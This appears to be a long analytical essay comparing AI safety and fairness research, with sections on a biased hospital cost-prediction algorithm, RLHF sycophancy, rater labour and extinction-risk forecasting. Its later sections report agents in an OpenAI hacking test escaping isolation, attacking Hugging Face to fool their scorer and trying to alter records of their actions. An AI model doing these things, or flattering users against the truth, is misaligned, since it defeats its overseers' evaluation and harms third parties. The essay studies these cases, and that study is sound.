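If the two schools were describing the same failures in different words, a repair that satisfied one would also satisfy the other. One way to check is to describe the fault in a single system in each school's terms. One repair to an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care largely satisfied both schools, but the repairs for chatbots trained on human ratings are mostly different.

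### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals offer patients with complicated illnesses a care management programme, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that health systems used it for about 100 million people. Working with a large academic hospital, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity its developers had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely can. Their sample covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and doctors considered the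 rest of the top 45%.

The researchers compared black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function. In a simulation, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

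The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year, about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on the reasons. Poorer people find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, even with insurance. Many black patients also trust doctors less, and some doctors treat them differently. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 and the other $8,200. The algorithm ranks the first higher, and a perfect prediction of cost would do the same.

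A safety engineer would call this a misspecified objective. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but trained the software to find those with the highest costs. To test how much this choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

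| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Moving from the bottom row to the top captures more of the cost and less of the illness, so cost is a hackable proxy by Skalse and colleagues' definition, although there was no intent to cheat here. The remedy is a better label. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

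A fairness researcher would describe the same events as an injustice. A company sold a ranking that hospitals relied on, and it gave black patients a smaller chance of help than equally ill white patients because the health system had spent less on black patients in the past. This description includes people the engineering one leaves out.

| | A misspecified objective | An injustice with a responsible party |
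|---|---|---|
| The failure | The software predicted cost in place of need | Equally ill black patients were less likely to get extra care |
| What becomes visible | Even perfect predictions of cost would leave the gap | Who chose the label, who relied on it and who missed out |
| The remedy | Retrain the software on a measure of health | Retrain it, review the patients it passed over, let outsiders audit it and improve access to care |

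Each statement of the problem helps in solving the other. The last column of the first table shows that the choice between the second and third labels matters a good deal to black patients. An engineer who looked only at totals might miss this, because the two labels capture similar shares of illness, 13.0% and 14.8%. Someone who saw only the injustice might have tried remedies that were already in place. The developers had already removed race from the data, and doctors already made the final decision for most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

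Retraining the software would therefore be high on both lists. It would help future patients, but not someone who had needed a nurse in 2014. The article doesn't name the manufacturer or the hospital. That doesn't prevent anyone from correcting a label, but it is a serious obstacle for a patient who wants an explanation.

### A chatbot trained on human ratings

Companies train chatbots much as Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained their simulated robots, with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human approval is again the proxy, and these chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, a failure researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

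The engineering question is whether this training teaches a model to please its raters instead of telling the truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Suppose a user says something false and the model can either agree or correct it. Before the training, the model agrees with probability *p*. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns a reward of *r*₁ and every correction earns *r*₀. After training, the probability of agreeing is

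*p*e^(*βr*₁) / [*p*e^(*βr*₁) + (1 − *p*)e^(*βr*₀)]

where *β* is the strength with which training pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model started at 50% and agreeing earns one point more than correcting, a *β* of 1 raises the probability of agreeing to 73%, and a *β* of 2 raises it to 88%. If correcting earns the extra point, a *β* of 1 lowers it to 27%. Real answers of each kind earn different rewards, so a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can tip the balance even if corrections score better on average.

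To find out how often reward models favor agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then generated many answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

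Their remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the model agrees with something false. In the example above, a penalty of one point would return the model to 50%. But training then needs an automatic detector of agreement, which is another proxy, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked inside models instead. They found a small set of components that carry the user's stated opinion. Switching these off reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. When the user gave no opinion and only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of components was responsible for the sycophancy.

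Both remedies work without anyone knowing who the raters were. The fairness-focused statement of the problem starts with whose ratings count and the conditions under which people gave them. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports on an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers for six years. Outlier, a platform belonging to the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States to evaluate AI answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Medical training explains some of that difference. But the platform controls everyone's pay and conditions, and its terms let it close an account without warning and for any reason.

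Other accounts describe similar problems. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Victoria, a communications expert who did this kind of work for a leading AI laboratory. The client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that ran over. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unpaid training time, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards among the workers' complaints. In California, Scale AI and other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses. The defendants deny breaking the law, and as of 17 November 2026 the judge had not ruled on final approval.

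The responsible party is harder to identify here than in the hospital case. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites research by the Dutch non-profit SOMO that found Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia using at least 30 intermediaries for data work. In April 2026 one such intermediary, Sama, announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract there. The people who lost their jobs weren't all chatbot raters, and some did data work for Meta's smart glasses. But raters can also find it hard to establish who is responsible when an AI company designs the task and a platform sets the pay, because each can blame the other.

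### Do better ratings fix both problems?

Some evidence connects the two statements. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used an AI model to grade how much the answers in three large collections of human ratings agreed with the user. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the one that agreed less.

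| Collection | Who rated the answers | Preference for agreement, all claims | Preference for agreement, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. For invalid moral claims, the three collections differ a great deal, but they also contain different questions and answers, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from the raters. Still, whether ratings reward flattery seems to depend partly on who gives them and what the company asks, so a safety engineer has a practical reason to care about whose ratings count. Bhattacharjee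 and colleagues recommend representative groups of raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake, and that independent raters would reduce this effect.

Working conditions could matter too. A rater with two minutes for a long answer can't check its sources and may reward whatever sounds right. This is plausible, but testing it would require having raters with and without time pressure judge the same answers.

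Even so, a company could solve either problem without solving the other. It could pay every rater generously and still produce a flattering chatbot, because well-paid people also like answers that agree with them. Or it could remove the flattery by penalizing it and keep withholding Victoria's pay. Some sycophancy doesn't come from raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

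### Who chose the target?

Both engineering statements assume the target is known, whether it is finding the sickest patients or telling users the truth. Raji and Dobbe (2024) object to this assumption in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which compares three of the five problems in the 2016 cleaning robot paper with real cases. The 2016 paper defines an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system whose designer had a certain objective in mind. Raji and Dobbe reply that safety depends on many people besides the designer, some of whom may never have shared the objective.

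Their first cases are two fatal car crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Arizona. The software hadn't recognised a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could have reviewed how operators behaved, but rarely did, and American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 Tesla crash, the driver could have overridden the car, but he had come to rely on it and wasn't ready to act. These cases show that a safety feature can work as designed and still fail because of the people and company around it. Nobody wanted either crash, so neither case involves a dispute about the target.

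Netflix is a better example of that. The company exposed customers' records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued. Customers lost privacy for the sake of the company's goal. Raji and Dobbe argue that powerful companies sometimes choose goals they know are against other people's interests, and "side effect" is a misleading name for harm that someone has knowingly accepted. They also include the harm done in making a system, such as the exploitation of poorly paid annotators. A chatbot's reward function doesn't include how the company treats these workers.

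*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) explains why more data can't settle a dispute about the target. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, when a system has yet to learn what would be best, from normative indeterminacy, when people have not agreed on a standard and there is nothing yet to learn. Stuart Russell's best-known proposal, a machine that starts out unsure what people prefer and learns by observing them, addresses the uncertainty. It works less well where people's behaviour is hard to observe or where they object to being watched, and it can't learn a standard that people haven't agreed on.

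More medical records could help the hospital algorithm predict which patients will be sickest, but they couldn't settle whether the hospital should give a scarce place to the sickest patient, the patient a nurse could help most or the one whose care would save the most money. Dobbe and colleagues call this a hard choice, a term they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang, because the options matter about equally but in such different ways that no common scale can rank them. The choice is political because the people who have to make it have different interests and unequal power.

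The manufacturer made that choice in the line of code that set cost as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that predicting cost was reasonable in one respect, because the programme existed partly to save money. A manager who cared mainly about savings could deny that the objective was misspecified. The corrected label, which combined health with cost, also required a choice. The article describes researchers and the manufacturer working it out and doesn't mention any patients being involved. I still think the new label is much fairer, but calling the change a technical correction hides that somebody decided how to weigh illness against money.

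Chatbots raise the same difficulty once a conversation moves beyond facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed separate categories for contested claims and for claims based on religion or values, because no reference book covers when a chatbot should contradict someone's morals, which leaves the decision to whoever writes the grading instructions.

Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected by a system to be able to object at every stage and change its specification. If dissent persists, developers should keep the option of not designing the system. Raji and Dobbe's example of IBM's cancer adviser supports keeping that option. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center invested $62 million in the tool. Privacy laws kept it from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journals. A promising new drug then won approval on results from only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer.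 Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but the tool couldn't adapt to so few cases. The project shut down before doctors had enough confidence to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe conclude that machine learning suits some tasks, such as finding patterns in genetic data, much better than others.

Refusal has limits, and Dobbe and colleagues consider it an open question whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer society. As in Amsterdam, scrapping the software would return the choice to people, in this case doctors whose standards are unwritten. The cost label was at least explicit, so Obermeyer and colleagues could find it and test alternatives. Formal objectives can therefore expose a political choice as well as hide one, if outsiders can see them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) extends the broader criticism to the International AI Safety Report.

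### Are demands for justice too vague to build?

Engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but that they often can't tell from these calls what to change in a model or its training. Without knowing what would count as success, they also can't test for it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* refers to this as the scoping argument.

The reply applies to parts of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. Dobbe and colleagues ask developers to practise "solidarity", "context discernment" and "stewardship", and to include enough perspectives to reach a legitimate consensus while keeping the requirements feasible. An engineer could reasonably ask how many perspectives are enough and what to do if two groups of patients want opposite things. The framework gives her questions to discuss but no rule for ending the discussion, apart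 from the option of not building the system.

But a demand can be precise even if an engineer can't add it to a model. "Pay raters for their training time" is clearer than "make the chatbot truthful", and an inspector could check it quickly. Demands to publish the label that an algorithm predicts, or to contact patients whom a faulty score passed over, are just as clear and easy to check. These demands are addressed to companies and hospitals, and the scoping argument is weak against them, though it is strong against slogans.

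Engineering targets also start out vague. To measure sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to sort users' claims into seven categories and chatbots' responses into seven more, then compare the automatic grades with human judgments. Obermeyer and colleagues had to turn "health" into something they could count, and a count of chronic conditions gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one. Both teams made a vague idea testable by making choices that other people could dispute. Because such choices are open to dispute, researchers have good reason to make them openly, but not to avoid them.

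### What gets lost in translation

Restating an injustice as an engineering problem leaves out the question of who chose the goal and the option of not building the system. Each row of the table comparing labels assumes that software will rank the patients, so no row can represent a hospital that hires more nurses and has less need to ration their help. The restatement also leaves out people who have already been harmed. An engineer could add a term for raters' welfare to a chatbot's reward function, but that wouldn't get Victoria paid.

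Restating an engineering problem as an injustice leaves out whether people could still correct the failure in a far more capable system. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure illness independently, from diagnoses and blood tests. The hospital algorithm couldn't recognise an audit and behave differently during one, and it couldn't stop the manufacturer from replacing it. Independent checking is already harder with chatbots, because raters can't always follow the proofs and software they judge, and higher pay and a more representative group of raters wouldn't solve that.

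More capability may make the problem worse. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy tends to rise with model size, and *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that further training on human preferences can increase it. Both rely on earlier experiments, some from 2022, and a tendency to flatter is still very different from resisting correction. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* proposes a connection, which is still a hypothesis: flattery under normal conditions and harmful behaviour under threat could be two strategies with a common origin.

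The hospital algorithm scored patients for years before anyone published the fault, and the discovery still came in time to be useful. A safety researcher wants to know whether the discovery would still come in time if a system could conceal its faults or prevent its own replacement.

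## What counts as evidence of a risk

Obermeyer and colleagues could prove the fault in the hospital algorithm because they had the records of almost 50,000 patients. Nobody can collect such records for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to study it. Fairness-focused researchers therefore tend to start from documented harm to identifiable people, while longtermists tend to start from a reasoned forecast of disaster.

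### Documented harm and reasoned forecasts

In Chicago, 65-year-old Michael Williams spent nearly a year in jail because of an alert from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones meant to detect gunfire. According to *Outlaw AI’s 'Jim Code' Now* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chicago Crusader, the software first classed the sound as a firecracker, and an employee then relabelled it a gunshot. The city paid Williams $500,000. Its inspector general found that only about 9% of ShotSpotter alerts produced evidence of a gun crime.

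The best argument for relying on cases like this is that other people can check them. Williams can testify, the company can dispute his account, and a court can order compensation. This standard also makes it harder for powerful people to get laws passed based on what they imagine. The AI Now Institute applies the same standard to the industry's promises. It wants evidence of "tangible, material benefits" before society rebuilds its energy supply and public institutions around AI, and it doesn't accept predictions about curing cancer as a substitute.

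This standard tends to err by treating a risk that has no victims yet as no risk at all. The evidence can also come late. The people whom Michigan's software falsely accused of fraud suffered the harm before anyone could document it.

Forecasts can allow governments to act before harm appears. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a government that waited until people became ill would have faced decades of further damage. The case for acting early is even stronger when a loss is irreversible, as extinction is.

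Forecasters typically go wrong by mistaking a plausible story for knowledge. Chemists could test the reactions behind Molina and Rowland's forecast in a laboratory. AI researchers had no such check in the 1950s, when some of them predicted machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. According to the British magazine Prospect, a computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997, and IBM had built that one purely to play chess. Sceptics make forecasts too. In 2022 Raji and colleagues dismissed worries about losing control of AI, and that forecast looks weaker now than it did then.

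### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

Forecasts of extinction often include a probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. It considers three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

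People usually estimate a risk by counting past cases. An insurer estimates your risk of a car accident from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

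A tested theory can sometimes serve as evidence when there are no past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together these give a defensible probability of such a disaster. For AI, the nearest equivalent is estimates of how much computing power would match a human brain. Those estimates are much less reliable, and they don't address whether people would lose control of the resulting system.

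The remaining kind of evidence is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections. The two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade one another.

| | Low end (25th percentile) | Median | High end (75th percentile) |
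|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The high end of the experts' estimates is at least a hundred times the low end of the superforecasters' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment about two forecasters to question whether we should trust whoever has the best record. The first always knows and reports the true probability of an event. The second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to tell from their scores that the first is better.

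Call the second forecaster's floor *ε*, here 0.01. Their answers differ only for the small share *ε* of events whose true probability lies below the floor. With the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, the second forecaster loses about *ε* on each of those, so her average score over all events is worse by only about *ε*². Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, and the number of forecasts needed to see past the luck is roughly

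*N* ≈ 1/*ε*⁴ = 100 million

With another common method, the Brier score, the number of forecasts needed is about 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion. Nobody will ever make that many, so a lifetime of accurate predictions can't show that someone is right to say 1% instead of one in a million.

The argument is weaker for larger probabilities. If the second forecaster never went below 10%, the test would need about 10,000 forecasts by the same formula, and a large forecasting project could collect that many. It could therefore detect someone who habitually exaggerates small risks to 10%, at least on ordinary questions. But there is still the more basic difficulty that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting superintelligence.

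Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join the safety community or take up forecasting, and few later events can correct their views. Logarithmic scoring may also lead unsure forecasters to err upwards, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

They deliberately leave out most reasons why the figures might be too low. In their view, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. That is a respectable rule about who must prove what before a government acts, but it isn't a reason to believe that the true risk is low.

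### Declining to estimate is also a decision

Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected restrictions on AI development, which they called unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, objected in the discussion on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. A government that refuses to name a probability still has to either restrict AI or leave it alone, and either choice makes sense only if the risk is on the right side of some threshold.

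The line is easy to find in a simple case. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs 1,000. If the disaster has probability *p*, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × 1,000 > 1

that is, when *p* is above 0.001. Now suppose that all anyone can say about *p* is that it lies between 0.0001 and 0.1. At the bottom of that range, the precaution costs ten times as much as it saves on average. At the top, it saves a hundred times what it costs. The estimate can't decide the matter, and neither can the remark that the estimate is unreliable.

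Averaging forecasts doesn't necessarily settle whether a risk exceeds the threshold. If nine equally credible forecasters say 0.0001 and one says 0.1, their mean is about 0.01, ten times the threshold, while their median is 0.0001, a tenth of it. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, warned that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. He has a point, because here a single forecaster puts the mean above the threshold. But anyone who wants to minimise expected losses should use the mean, since a one-in-ten chance that the alarmed forecaster is right justifies the precaution. More forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether to maximise expected value when the probability estimates are this unreliable.

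The range matters less when the precaution costs little. The tournament medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, are both above the threshold of 0.1%, so the typical member of each group would take the precaution. They would disagree if the threshold rose to 1%, which would happen if the precaution cost 10, or if it cost 1 but removed only a tenth of the risk. Another reader of the 2024 essay noted that a government needs to know how much a particular law would reduce the probability of doom, and that an estimate of the probability doesn't provide this.

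The size of the loss also matters. A longtermist who counts future generations might replace the 1,000 in the example with a billion, and then a one-in-a-billion chance is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything one gives up on earth. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Englander accepted that, but wanted the policies to be good enough if the risk turns out to be high. Testing AI systems before release might meet both conditions, but a worldwide halt to AI development would not, because it would be very expensive if the risk were negligible.

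### Waiting for evidence and looking for it

A government could also pay for research into the risk. In the same example, suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.1. Always taking the precaution costs 1. If researchers could discover which probability is right, the government would take the precaution only if the probability was 0.1, and its average cost would fall to 0.55. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.45 for the research, provided the answer arrives before the disaster.

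"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", a 2025 paper by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns that governments can systematically neglect some risks if they demand a high standard of proof before they regulate. It notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so requiring proof before regulation gives them an incentive not to look for it. The paper proposes 15 goals for laws that would help people find, study and debate AI risks.

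Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy", published in *Science*, that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should also help produce evidence rather than simply wait for it. They called, for instance, for encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

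The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both support laws that uncover evidence. They differ more over how to interpret a lack of evidence in the meantime. Casper and colleagues attribute it partly to weak regulation and worry most about the harm from waiting, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules based on weak claims.

Fairness researchers have good reason to side with Casper on this, because requiring documented harm protects people only if someone has the power to obtain the documents. If the claimants in Idaho had needed to prove the fault before they could see the benefits formula, they could never have proved it.

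### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own expectations in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they see in both utopian and dystopian visions.

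They expect slower change mainly because of the gap between what a system can do and what society does with it. In a July 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that greater capability will take decades to have large effects, good or bad, because so many things have to go right first. He also calls existential worries valid and is glad that people are researching them.

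This is also a forecast, and it depends on a reference class. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor denied that the industrial revolution was evidence about the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI. A year later they used earlier technologies to predict how AI will spread. They could fairly reply that they were drawing broad lessons, which the 2024 essay allowed, rather than calculating a probability. Even so, the comparison works only if AI resembles electricity in the respects that matter. Longtermists deny that it does, because they think an AI, unlike a power station, could look for ways around the people who run it.

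In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Some fairness-minded critics dislike the label "normal technology" for a different reason. Audrey Watters, who writes critically about technology in education, rejected it in a November 2026 talk, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

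### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Until the summer of 2026, both schools lacked a well-documented case of AI systems escaping their makers' controls. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

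Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. They also researched how to alter the records of their actions, with some small successes.

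OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models got onto the internet and compromised parts of both companies' systems, and describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release, that the models ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, and that the incident didn't affect its customers' data. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

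METR took no payment for the investigation, although it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did is solid by the standards of this field, but they could produce it only because OpenAI gave them access.

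### A warning shot or a faulty product?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. The Nation quotes her as saying that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far the attack went toward a takeover, not the probability of one, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. Her reasoning is easier to assess. She argues that a future group of agents could cover its tracks better, and that companies could patch the visible problem without fixing its cause.

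Paul Christiano told Ghaffary that he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. David Krueger, Casper's co-author, told Democracy Now! that such incidents are "what we should expect", given how little developers understand their systems and how primitive the techniques for controlling them are.

Timnit Gebru appeared on the same programme on 1 October. In the interview, which Truthout republished as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), she complained that technology leaders market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks they do this to get rules they can police themselves and to avoid liability under existing laws. Earlier, when someone asked her to debunk a dramatic account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she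 hadn't spent decades on research to explain that the Cookie Monster isn't real.

Emily Bender told Prospect that she was troubled by "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where journalists trust people inside the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and label everyone else "sceptics". She had argued in 2023 that predictions of doom also serve as advertising, because a program that could take over the world must be impressive.

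Her warning is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own product, but a weaker reason to discount the METR report, which describes particular messages and actions and doesn't help OpenAI's reputation for competence. The Nation, a left-wing magazine that wants AI companies tightly regulated, similarly objects to people dismissing Coxon's resignation as advertising, since it is hard to see how an employee advertises a company by denouncing it as he leaves.

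Gebru's reading explains much of the case. OpenAI set agents impossible tasks, ran them with reduced safeguards and let them share software through which they could reach one another. The agents' cleverness doesn't excuse those choices. The case also meets most of the fairness-focused school's conditions for a well-posed problem, since Hugging Face could demand compensation from OpenAI. But it didn't involve a deployed system, so a law that covers only products on the market would not cover it.

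But "faulty" covers very different faults. Unlike a program that crashes, the agents worked out that attacking Hugging Face and hiding evidence could help them get a good score, though nobody had told them to do either. A reader of Cotra's post suggested that the system might simply be trying very hard to complete its task, and that deceiving the evaluator is a useful way to do so. This is close to the longtermists' own argument about instrumental convergence, which never required malice or a wish for power. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave like this for the sake of a trivial goal, but much weaker evidence that they could do so on a scale that people couldn't reverse.

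### Why the incident didn't settle the argument

An observation helps us choose between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose one person gives a future AI takeover a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.01%. Both think an attack like this one is three times as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in a world that isn't. After the attack, the first should raise her estimate to about 3%, and the second should raise his to about 0.03%. They have learned equally from the evidence, but if both support the precaution only when the probability is above 0.1%, she already supported it before the attack and he still opposes it.

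They may not agree on the ratio either. If careless companies would produce incidents like this whether or not a takeover is coming, as Gebru's account implies, then the ratio is close to one and nobody should change their view much. Krueger wouldn't change his much either, but because he already expected this. People who had predicted that companies would keep such systems under control had the most to learn.

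Kapoor and Narayanan were among them, and they revised their view in September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing models. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in some fields, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

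Their new position takes something from each side. They agree with security specialists that known methods would have prevented the attack, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They agree with the safety community that the problem will get harder, because today's methods won't be enough for more capable agents. They would put additional money into control, which restricts what an agent can do from the outside, before alignment, which tries to change the agent itself. The safety researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) are more pessimistic and doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

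Kapoor and Narayanan think the events also support their claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless, because the rogue agents were bad at hiding and the public reacted fiercely. That is true of the known incidents, but agents that hid successfully wouldn't be among them, so we can't tell how many did. The Nation also reports that outsiders had to expose several of the hacks, and warnings that depend on luck and outside investigators may not come every time.

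Better investigations could reduce the disagreement between these readings. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had rewarded this behaviour. Gebru's account would look stronger if the cause was one badly designed training run, while Cotra's would look stronger if the behaviour returned after the company had fixed every known fault.

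### What both sides now accept

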